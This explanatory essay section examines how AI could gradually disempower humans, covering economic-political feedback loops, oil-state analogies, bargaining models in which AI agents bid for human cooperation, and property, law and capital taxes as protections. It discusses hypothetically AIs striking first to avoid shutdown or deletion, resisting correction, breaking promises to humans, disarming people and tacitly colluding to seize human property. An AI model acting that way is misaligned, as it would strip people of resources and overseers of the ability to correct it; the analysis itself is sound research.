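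### How losses spread from one domain to another

When people lose power in one part of society, they usually turn to another for help. Workers who lose their jobs ask the government for support, and citizens whose government ignores them turn to the press. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all these defences at the same time. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more people.

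People who turn to one domain to make up for losses in another also become more dependent on the first. If the state pays everyone an income to replace lost wages, people depend on the state more while it needs them less.

A simple example shows how this could lead to a tipping point. Suppose people's influence over the economy and over the state each has a score from 0 to 100, and automation lowers both scores by 5 points a year. People use their influence in each domain to regain influence in the other. A score of 100 in one lets them win back 8 points a year in the other, and lower scores proportionally less. The table compares two countries where people's economic influence has already fallen to 50.

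| Year | Country A: economy | Country A: state | Country B: economy | Country B: state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| 10 | 61 | 74 | 53 | 61 |
| 20 | 71 | 77 | 49 | 53 |
| 30 | 86 | 89 | 37 | 38 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 9 |

People recover if the two scores average more than 62.5 and lose everything if the average is lower. In country B, economic influence rises for the first nine years while political influence falls, so someone who watched only the economy would think the government's help was working. The numbers are invented, and real influence doesn't fit on one scale, but similar tipping points can arise whenever each domain relies on the other to defend it.

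Nobody in the example plans the outcome. Each company automates to save money, each ministry buys software that works faster than its staff, and each viewer picks the programme they like best. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents rather than one.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence to become effectively irreversible, because people would need influence to win it back. They think it could end in human extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that dependence on AI makes a loss permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence. A city that depends on one electricity company can still replace the company's managers if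 someone else knows how to run the grid and a court will enforce the change.

### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it gets much of its revenue from rents, such as oil income, that few of its people help produce. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more likely to be authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports didn't. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the income usually goes to them rather than to the government.

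He found at least some support for three explanations:

- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say.
- They can spend more on their security forces.
- Growth based on oil doesn't bring the social and cultural changes that tend to lead to democracy.

The idea that taxes lead people to demand a say in government comes mainly from the history of England and France. The political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence for it in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy.

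In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory of the resource curse to AI. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. Once AI does the work, they argue, spending on schools no longer pays for itself. They expect AI to weaken the incentive to look after people more than oil does. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. They also have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, whereas AI would keep improving.

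Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no such effect (*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, 2008). Comparisons between countries can mislead because something else may explain both dependence on oil and lack of democracy. For example, a corrupt government may drive away every industry except oil, which can only be extracted where the deposits are.

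Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. The data start in 1800, but no country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the rents. Governments then seized the companies' assets or negotiated better deals. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it.

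The effect of AI on a state may depend on whether the state collects the profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models the UK, finds that ordinary corporate tax would collect almost none of the rent from AI, because firms would pay it abroad as tax-deductible licence fees. Unlike a rentier state, a government in that position would still want taxable workers, but it might have little money to help people who had lost their jobs.

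Oil also seems to have different effects in different places. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 a year per person in resource rents, and neither was a democracy. Yet between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, lists Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the figures above.

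The biggest problem with the analogy is that the strongest evidence concerns dictatorships. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian regimes last. This doesn't show that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that strong democracies have escaped the curse, but doubt that many countries could copy Norway.

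They also suggest treating government revenue that looks like an oil state's as a warning sign that the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the poorest countries in the world, gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to the share Norway gets from oil. So we can learn little from the source of a government's revenue unless we also know whether its citizens can hold it to account.

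### Votes without economic leverage

One objection is that AI wouldn't take away anyone's vote, and people can have political influence without working. Most Americans over 65 have retired, for example, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians of both parties are reluctant to cut their pensions.

Governments support pensioners who no longer work, which is good evidence that they don't only serve people who are useful to them. But pensioners have children who work, and most workers expect to become pensioners. The officials who count the votes and the judges who settle disputes are also human. Nobody knows whether votes would have as much influence if hardly anyone worked and AI ran most of the government.

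Voters could also lose influence while elections continued. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set in about 2049 in which elected representatives mostly approve whatever AI systems recommend. The scenario is speculative, but ministers would have a clear incentive to follow the AI's advice, because they would get the blame if they rejected it and turned out to be wrong, but would have an excuse if they had followed it.

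AI could also make citizens more powerful. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer could use AI to read a 400-page planning bill and write a detailed response. The property company already had lawyers, so AI narrows the gap between them. But AI may widen the gap where influence depends on volume. If lobbying works by sending each legislator a thousand well-researched arguments, whoever can afford the most computing power has an advantage. The effect will therefore depend largely on whether institutions give more weight to the number of people who support a proposal or to the amount of material they receive.

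### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička makes the fullest case that people would fight back. He complains that theories of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He thinks resistance could be stronger this time because many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals who know how to organise. He also expects Europe, China and the US to respond differently, which makes a uniform global loss of influence less likely.

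Suppose that, in the earlier example, strikes and protests win back 4 points a year in each domain once people have lost all their influence, and proportionally less before that. People then lose everything only if their average score falls below 25, rather than 62.5, so country B recovers. If strikes and protests win back more than 5 points a year, people never lose everything.

But resistance may weaken as AI improves. Drago and Laine expect governments to use AI to spot nearly every serious threat to their power, and cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising. A strike also achieves less against an employer that no longer needs the strikers. The Luddites broke looms but did not stop the machines, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

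People may also notice their loss of influence too late. Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, ran large survey experiments in the US and found that people saw a power grab as much more threatening than the earlier steps that make it possible. She studied politicians, not AI, but most steps towards gradual disempowerment, such as a tax office replacing its clerks with software, would look even more harmless.

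Jedlička's evidence makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues' argument works even if some people resist, as long as their resistance is weaker than the pressure to automate. There is no good estimate of the strength of either.

### Attempts to measure the loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how much time people spend with AI rather than each other, and whether laws are becoming too complex for humans to understand. These figures are useful, but they mostly measure how much people use AI. A country could use AI for nearly everything and still do what its voters want.

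*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed a severe risk of this, but the rate was higher in conversations about subjects such as relationships. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so a company that trained its AI to please them could make the problem worse.

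The study also suggests how harm to individuals could spread to institutions. People will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI working alone. A team whose work reflects its human members' values poorly can still win customers and readers if that work costs less.

Attempts to model the whole process are at an early stage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* presents it as a flowchart from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents current human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but a low value doesn't show whether people could regain their influence.

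A more direct test would track how often governments do what their citizens want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with US policy on 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that average citizens had little independent influence once they accounted for the views of rich people and interest groups, although other researchers dispute this. Repeating such studies as governments automate could show whether policy follows public opinion less closely where officials and tax revenue depend less on human work.

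## What humans can gain when AI agents bid for their cooperation

As long as AI agents need human help, they have to bid against each other for it, which should benefit people. This is probably the strongest reason to prefer many divided AIs to a single AI or a coalition. Mohseni's bargaining model shows how much people could gain from this bidding and when the gains would run out.

### Dividing one unit of resources

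In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources: humans get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. In this version, the AI doesn't care about humans, so it gives them resources only in return for their help.

The value of that help depends on the AI's independence, θ, the fraction of its full output that it could produce with no human contribution. This fraction ranges from 0, for an AI that can produce nothing without people, to 1, for an AI that doesn't need them.

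Humans need a share *x*ₕ to be as well off as they were before AI. In the earlier example, with resources four times as productive, *x*ₕ is 0.25.

The bargain also depends on what each side would get if they reached no agreement. Mohseni assumes that the AI would then have all the resources but could produce only a fraction θ of its full output. Humans would lose part of their former welfare, either in a conflict or because the AI outbid them for land and energy.

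Suppose the AI could produce 100 units with all the resources and human help. If it gives humans a share *x*, it produces 100(1 − *x*). Without them it produces 100θ. It therefore gains from an agreement only if

*x* < 1 − θ.

Humans are better off than before AI only if *x* is greater than *x*ₕ, so an agreement can leave both sides better off only if *x*ₕ < 1 − θ. Making the AI ten times as capable doesn't change this condition, because its output rises tenfold with or without human help.

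### Why the bidding stops

Now suppose two AIs with θ = 0.6 want human help, and people can work with only one of them. The loser will produce 60 units alone. If the first AI offers people a share of 0.3, it would keep 70 units, so the second gains by offering 0.35. However many such AIs bid, the offers stop rising at 0.4, because the winner then keeps 60 units and would do just as well by losing.

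If θ is 0.9, the loser produces 90 units, so the bidding stops at 0.1, below the 0.25 that humans need. The table applies Mohseni's welfare formula to the highest bid in each case.

| Independence (θ) | Highest share that rivals would bid | Human welfare (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 149 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 126 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 52 |

A single AI with all the bargaining power would offer people only slightly more than they would have without an agreement. If they would lose half their former welfare without one, they would get a share of just under 0.1 and a welfare of 50 in every row. Competition among AIs therefore raises human welfare from 50 to 126 when θ is 0.6, but only from 50 to 52 when θ is 0.9.

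Rivalry could also delay the point at which people become worse off than they were before AI. In Mohseni's simulation, described earlier, AI becomes more independent and better at bargaining as its capability rises. If it doesn't care about humans, it leaves them worse off than before AI from 27% of the way through. But until 63% of the way through, AI could still gain from a deal that left humans better off than before. If rivals bid the most they could without losing from the deal, humans would not become worse off until the 63% point.

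These benefits require real competition among the AIs. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. An AI may also break its promise later. One that promised people a share of 0.4 when θ was 0.6 would gain by breaking the promise once θ reached 0.9, and no rival would then offer more than 0.1. He therefore recommends binding AIs to future terms while people can still stop the transition.

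Competition also gives AI firms a stronger reason to stop needing people, because bidding raises the price of human help. In the example, each AI ends up with 60 units whether it wins or loses. An AI that raised its independence to 0.8 could produce 80 units alone, a gain of 20. A single AI that paid people a share of 0.1 would already keep 90 units, so it would gain nothing by doing the same.

### When people undercut each other

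People compete with each other too. Suppose an AI can't run without technicians, and either of two towns could supply all it needs. The technicians' help is worth 40 units to the AI, and each town would have 10 units without a deal. If one town asks for 40, the other can ask for 35, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 10. Mohseni proves that identical groups get only what they would have had without a deal, however much the AI depends on them.

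He analyses the two kinds of competition separately, but in practice both sides would compete, and the outcome depends on which side is scarcer. If three AIs each need a town and there are only two towns, the AIs bid the price up, whereas with two AIs and three towns, the towns bid it down.

Direct bidding by AI agents for human help is still tiny. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman, a website publicised as a place where AI agents can hire people. Only 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, and those accounts used 20 names. Of the 779 listings, 404 had been cancelled. One competing site had a single listing and another had none. The labels don't show whether an AI decided to hire anyone. But these listings exclude most of AI's demand for human help, which comes from companies that employ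 people to build and run data centres.

People may keep some advantage because others prefer to deal with them. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which three players bargained and two could make a deal without the third. In groups where some players were labelled human and others AI, those labelled human were part of 88.2% of deals, compared with 83.5% for those labelled AI, and they also got better terms. Such a preference could help people who sell to other people, but an AI agent choosing a supplier may not share it.

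### Who controls chips and power

A group can avoid being undercut if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, or if all the suppliers act together. Human suppliers may therefore need to form a coalition to benefit from competition among the AIs.

Computer chips are a plausible example. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra calls the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC a bottleneck whose capacity AI companies are already straining. Lee adds that thousands of its workers have knowledge that is hard to write down. He thinks it could take decades to restart the factories if everyone in the industry disappeared, even if the machines and textbooks were left behind.

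Electricity gives people less leverage, because many places can supply it. A US state with spare power can't ask for much if its neighbour has spare power too. The states that offer tax breaks to data centres are already undercutting each other.

Control of chips protects the people who hold it, but they may not share the benefits. Mohseni simulates a society in which 5% of the population controls what AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. The rest of the population needs the AI to care about human welfare at much lower values of θ. When θ is only 0.5, they already need a level of care of 0.81, on a scale from 0 (no care) to 1 (perfect alignment).

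That difference comes from Mohseni's assumption that the rest of the population bargains from a weaker position and has more to lose in a conflict. If they had the same bargaining power and potential losses as the elite, they would need no care from the AI at θ = 0.5. The simulation still shows how humans could be better off on average while most were worse off.

### Leverage from threats and property

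People can also gain leverage by threatening to do damage. Suppose an AI with θ = 0.9 could produce 90 units alone, but people could cut that to 70 by shutting off its electricity. To avoid this, the AI would give people a share of up to 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 they need.

In general, the limit rises to

1 − θ + γ,

where γ is the damage people could do as a fraction of the AI's full output. If the AI became ten times as productive and people could still destroy only 20 units, γ would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 and the limit from 0.3 to 0.12. Once AI is fully independent, threats are the only leverage left in the model, and γ has to be greater than *x*ₕ to keep people as well off as before. Mohseni doesn't call this mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no humans.

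Rivalry could make threats much more effective, although Mohseni doesn't model this. Suppose ten agents each produce 100 units, and people can do 20 units of damage to only one of them. People put the agents in order and announce that they will strike the first one that hands over less than 15. The first agent hands over 15 to avoid losing 20. The second then knows it would be struck if it refused, so it does the same, and so do the rest. People collect 150 units, whereas the same threat against a single AI would get them at most 20.

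But this only works while the agents are divided. The other nine could save 135 units by persuading the first to refuse and compensating it for its loss.

Property can strengthen people's bargaining position by reducing what an AI could produce without them. The 1 − θ limit assumes that the AI could use all the resources if bargaining failed. If people owned half of them and could keep the AI out, an AI with θ = 0.9 would produce only 45 units alone, so it would accept a deal that left people with a share of up to 0.55. Even a fully independent AI would have to leave them half. Secure property could protect people far better than extra bidders, if they could still enforce their rights against AIs that no longer needed them.

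### How soon could AI do without people?

Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability. He accepts that this need not happen if new tasks for humans keep appearing.

In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations and repair its own robots. In January 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In their debate, Lee put the chance of one existing within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

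Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks robots mostly lack good enough software, while Lee thinks they also need better hands and must become cheaper to repair. He points to delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread six years ago but are still uncommon. Cotra also expects much more intelligent AI to find other routes, perhaps including tiny self-replicating machines.

A self-sufficient AI could still benefit from human help, so θ might be well below 1 when AI reaches Cotra's milestone. Independence also depends on what people let AI do. Being able to run a power station doesn't make an AI more independent while people still run it. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, because automation would be faster and cheaper.

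AI could do most tasks and still depend on people. If robots do 99% of the work in a mine but only a person can do the last 1%, the mine may produce nothing without people. Lee thinks many industries are like this, so a modern economy run by AI might still need tens of millions of human workers.

Those workers might still be badly paid. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks this could be technically possible at least a decade before robots can replace people. The AI would depend completely on its workers, but if almost anyone could do the work, they could undercut each other until they earned only what they would have had without the job.

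### How much would AI agents want?

The 1 − θ limit also assumes that an AI can always use more resources. If an AI needed only 30% of them to achieve its goal, leaving the other 70% to people would not hinder that goal, even if the AI were fully independent.

Mohseni makes a stronger assumption, which he calls the premise of insatiable goals. As AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from another unit of resources grows without bound, relative to the value humans would get from that unit when they are just as well off as before AI. This is why he expects that an independent AI would eventually need to be almost perfectly aligned. If it has all the bargaining power, it leaves people better off than before only if its alignment exceeds

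κ/(κ + *u*′),

where κ is its output per unit of resources and *u*′ is how much another unit would add to human welfare. In the example with *x*ₕ = 0.25, *u*′ is about 1.5. The required alignment is 0.40 if κ is 1 and 0.99 if κ is 100. (Alignment is again on a scale from 0 to 1, and the exact figures depend on how one measures each side's welfare.)

Mohseni also solved the model for thousands of combinations of assumptions. In cases where independence, bargaining power and humans' losses from conflict were all high, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't.

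An AI told to maximise profit could plausibly be insatiable, because more land and energy would nearly always help it. This is less plausible for an AI told to manage a warehouse. But competition makes it harder to rely on modest goals. The warehouse agent may have to expand to keep up with its rivals, and a single insatiable agent could take whatever the others left, then grow faster than they did. If there were only one AI, only its developers would need to give it a modest goal, but in a multipolar world every developer would need to do the same.

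### Would independent AIs leave people alone?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, is more hopeful about human irrelevance. In the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that as people lose influence, AIs can harm them more easily but have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers today almost never interfere with anyone's plans, so hardly anyone has a reason to attack them. If they controlled the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

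Barnett considers the objection that people kill wild animals without seeing them as a threat, for example by clearing forests. He thinks humans would fare better for these reasons:

- They can negotiate, trade and make agreements, even if they add little to the economy.
- AIs may adopt norms against harming less capable agents, because newer AIs will eventually surpass them too.
- Humans may be able to enhance their own abilities or upload their minds to computers.

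He also compares a falling human share to immigration, which can reduce existing residents' share of influence while making them better off.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that most people follow norms because they care what others think of them, and that AIs may not care. He expects AIs without such motives to keep looking for ways to profit by breaking the rules.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett only about AIs that don't want the resources people have. The history of hunter-gatherers supports this distinction, since they lost most of their land to farmers and herders, who often wanted it whether or not its inhabitants were a threat. If Barnett is right, AIs have less reason to attack people, but no less reason to outbid them.

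Even an AI with limited goals might not let people correct it. Mohseni accepts that people who care only about consumption would be cheap to satisfy, so such an AI would have little reason to harm them. But if people also value control, an AI with all the bargaining power must care about them enough to accept correction. Its alignment must be at least

ρ*g*/(ρ*g* + *c*),

where ρ is the chance that people would use full control to correct it, *g* is the value of its goal and *c* is how much people value control. If *g* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.4, the minimum is 0.50 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.67 when ρ is 1. More effective oversight therefore requires a better-aligned AI.

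Barnett's argument also conflicts with Mohseni's advice to preserve the ability to harm AI's interests. If people can cut off an AI's electricity, it has a reason to bargain with them, but also a reason to disarm them. Giving up that ability would make people less of an obstacle, but they would lose a way to stop AIs from taking their land.

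## Whether property, law and taxes can hold the human share

If humans kept enough land, houses and shares, they could live well on rent and dividends even after AI made their labour almost worthless. But AI agents would have to respect human property when they no longer needed its owners, and the property's value would have to keep pace with a growing economy.

### Choosing robots like a country to retire in

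The economist Robin Hanson argues for relying on law in *Prefer Law to Values*. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He doubts they would choose by studying surveys of each population's values. They would want friends nearby, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence. People choosing a place to retire might care less whether anyone there valued their skills. Hanson thinks life among vastly more capable robots would be like retirement in this way, so what matters most is that the robots obey the law and respect property.

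AI agents could have their own reasons to want property law. An agent that has built a power station doesn't want a rival to seize it. If the courts that protect the power station also protect a pensioner's shares, people benefit from a system that AIs maintain for themselves. Hanson therefore wants humans and AIs to use the same legal institutions, a point he repeats in *Chalmers Reply #2*. Division among AIs helps, because a single AI that owned everything would not need property law.

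*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* responds to readers who expected robots to exterminate people. Workers today could agree to rob or kill everyone who has retired, but they don't. The plan would be difficult to organise, the victims would hear about it and resist, and everyone who took part would have to worry about being next.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that AIs that shared our values would in principle be far better for us than AIs that merely traded with us. That seems right, but Hanson's proposal is most useful if developers can't build AIs that share our values.

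### Letting AIs own property and make contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs a stake in peace with humans. Under current law, an AI system is the property of its developer, which can delete or retrain it at any time. An AI with goals of its own would therefore have a reason to strike first, and people who expected this would have a reason to strike before it did.

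In one model, humans and an AI play a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help much, because it already expects people to shut it down. Promising not to shut it down isn't credible, because people could break the promise later.

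Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs some of the rights that companies already have, such as the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power and keep what it earned. In their example, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades each has gained more than 5,000, so peace is worth more than attacking.

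However, a side that expects an attack still gets more by attacking (1,000) than by continuing to trade (nothing), so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. The result also requires both sides to be patient. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. This limits Salib and Goldstein's claim that if the two sides valued later trades less, they would generally just need more of them.

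Salib and Goldstein admit that humans and AIs couldn't make an enforceable contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. They also accept that trade in resources protects people only until the resources have moved to whoever values them most. After that, AIs would again do best by seizing what people have, unless human labour was still valuable to them. Salib and Goldstein hope comparative advantage will keep human labour valuable for a long time, but the bookkeeper's falling wage ceiling suggests it might not be worth much.

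Their proposal is meant to prevent violence, but the human share could fall even if it succeeded. The contracts they describe would let AIs peacefully acquire one unit of computing power after another, but in Korinek's model of humans and machines, people are safest if AI agents own none of the scarce resources.

### Could AIs keep the law and drop it for humans?

AIs might continue to respect each other's property but stop respecting ours. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever someone stronger tries to dominate them. To rob humans safely, agents with most of the power would have to abandon this commitment at the same time, and anyone who suggested it would risk punishment before enough others had joined. This deterrent doesn't depend on compassion, so it could restrain AIs too. It could also protect people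 with almost no power, as long as there were many powerful agents and most of them upheld the law.

The fear of being robbed next may deter AI agents less than Hanson suggests. Suppose ten AI agents own 9 units each and humans own 10. The agents take everything from humans and share it equally, so each has 10 units, and then nine of them rob the tenth. Before the second robbery, each agent has a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 units and a nine-in-ten chance of gaining about 1.1, so its expected loss equals its expected gain. The agents therefore have a reason to hold back only if fighting destroys wealth or they particularly dislike risk.

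The post's main concern is a clear dividing line between humans and AIs. If every agent expects the others to stop defending humans, and only humans, they can all do so without secretly agreeing to it. They would also be less afraid of being next, because the line between humans and machines is an obvious place to stop. The post therefore recommends putting humans and AIs under the same laws, and suggests that a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations would help by blurring the line.

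Seizing human property in this way would require a coalition, even if only a tacit one. If rival AIs can't form coalitions, this danger is much smaller.

But people could lose the law's protection even if AI agents never form a coalition. Suppose it costs 8 units to pursue a claim against an AI-run firm, because the evidence runs to millions of pages. An agent that has lost 1,000 units will sue, but a person who has lost 5 won't. If firms notice this, each has a reason to cheat people and deal honestly with other agents.

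A single enforcer could also stop protecting one group. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism, then used the money to find more victims. The merchants' rivals didn't have to agree to anything. Foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't recover loans from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned. Even so, the king could do little to stop the seizures. An AI system that ran a country's courts and police might have similar power.

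### How saving dilutes human ownership

The human share can shrink even if every court is honest. Suppose all capital earns 10% a year. AI agents own 5 units of capital and reinvest everything they earn, so their wealth grows by 10% a year. Humans own 95 units and spend 60% of their returns, so their wealth grows by only 4% a year.

| Year | Human wealth | AI-held wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
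| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 25 | 253 | 54 | 82.4% |
| 50 | 675 | 587 | 53.5% |
| 75 | 1,800 | 6,359 | 22.1% |
| 100 | 4,798 | 68,903 | 6.5% |

After a century, humans are fifty times richer but own only 6.5% of the wealth. The agents' share grows because they spend less than people do, even though they are no better at investing. Selection would favour agents that spend less.

This outcome is compatible with the retirement Hanson expects for humans, who would have a comfortable but not central place in the robots' world. People could spend fifty times as much as before, but competition for land and other scarce things would reduce what that money could buy.

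The return may not stay at 10% while capital grows so much. If it were 5%, humans would still own 51% after 100 years. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, explains why returns used to fall as people saved more. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so extra capital became less valuable and workers more valuable. This limited how much of the economy's income went to the owners of capital. Trammell and Patel expect that limit to disappear once robots can do all the work, because robots don't need workers to use them.

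### Which humans would own the capital?

The table treats humans as a single owner, but most people own very little. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1%. If humans' 95 units were divided the same way, the poorer half would start with about 1 unit, a fifth of the AI agents' starting share.

Someone who earns a 10% return on their capital and spends 60% of that return needs $500,000 to live on $30,000 a year. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among the poorer half, real estate makes up about half of all wealth, and most of it is the homes they live in. Trammell and Patel doubt that a cheap house would gain much from automation, because it can't be used to make robots or computers.

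Thomas Piketty argued that, unless taxes or disasters prevent it, wealth becomes more concentrated over generations because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI replaces labour. Rich people can invest in private companies that most others can't, and these companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines that make their workers more productive.

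In a comment below the essay, a researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that AIs will probably end up owning the capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AIs would know sooner than people which kinds to buy. In the researcher's example, if AI agents earned 12% while humans earned 10%, the human share after a century would be about 1%.

Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of capital to belong to family trusts that limit what heirs can spend. If an AI managed such a trust and reinvested nearly everything, the trust's wealth would still count towards the human share, but no living person could use much of it.

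### Taxing capital held by AI

A 60% tax on the agents' returns would keep the human share at 95%, because AI-held wealth would then grow by 4% a year, the same as human wealth. This assumes that people spend all the revenue. If they invested some of it, their share would rise.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) calculates how much a government should tax if AI owned all the capital and the government cared only about humans. The paper compares this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to harvest later. In the simplest version, the best annual tax rate on the agents' capital plus that year's returns equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. For comparison, if capital returns 10% a year, a 60% tax on returns takes 6 of every 110 units, which is a 5.5% tax on capital plus returns.

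More generally, the best rate is

1 − β^σ × *R*^(σ−1),

where β is how much people value consumption next year relative to this year, *R* is how much AI-held capital would multiply in a year without the tax, and σ is how willing people are to delay consumption. With β = 0.96 and σ = 1, the rate is 4%. Korinek and Lockwood consider values of σ below 1 more realistic. With σ = 0.5 and *R* = 1.1, it rises to 6.6%. The table applies these rates to the earlier example.

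| Tax on AI-held capital | Growth of AI-held capital | Human share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6.5% |
| 4% | 5.6% | 80% |
| 5.5% | 4% | 95% |
| 6.6% | 2.8% | 98% |

Even the 4% tax would make a big difference. But the government in Korinek and Lockwood's model tries to maximise what people consume over time, not their share of wealth. People in the model own no capital and live entirely on the tax, so they would lose all their income if AI agents stopped paying it.

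The tax would also have to reach nearly all AI-held capital. If 1 of the agents' 5 units were moved to a country that doesn't tax it, the human share would fall to about 26% after 100 years, even with a 60% tax on the returns of the other 4. Governments would need to know which companies AI agents own and agree to tax them. Trammell and Patel worry that a country that attracted the most capital could soon outgrow countries that tried to punish it.

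A special tax on AIs would also set them apart from humans. Hanson warns that especially heavy taxes on uploads (human minds copied onto computers) might be unwise, because he thinks peace depends on integrating them into society. Trammell and Patel's main proposal avoids this problem by taxing all capital, at higher rates for larger owners. But such a tax might miss many small agents. Fifty agents that own 0.1 units each may all fall below the threshold even as their combined share grows, and an agent approaching the threshold could divide its wealth among copies of itself.

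Another of their suggestions, a minimum rate of spending, would apply to small owners too. If every human and AI had to spend at least 60% of their returns, the human share in the example would stay at 95%. Regulators would then have to judge what counts as spending, since an agent could report its investment in research as spending.

### Is a capital tax the only way?

Trammell and Patel call a global, progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, discusses this claim and their prediction that labour's share of income will fall to zero. He found it hard to follow an argument that combines how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that may be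 false.

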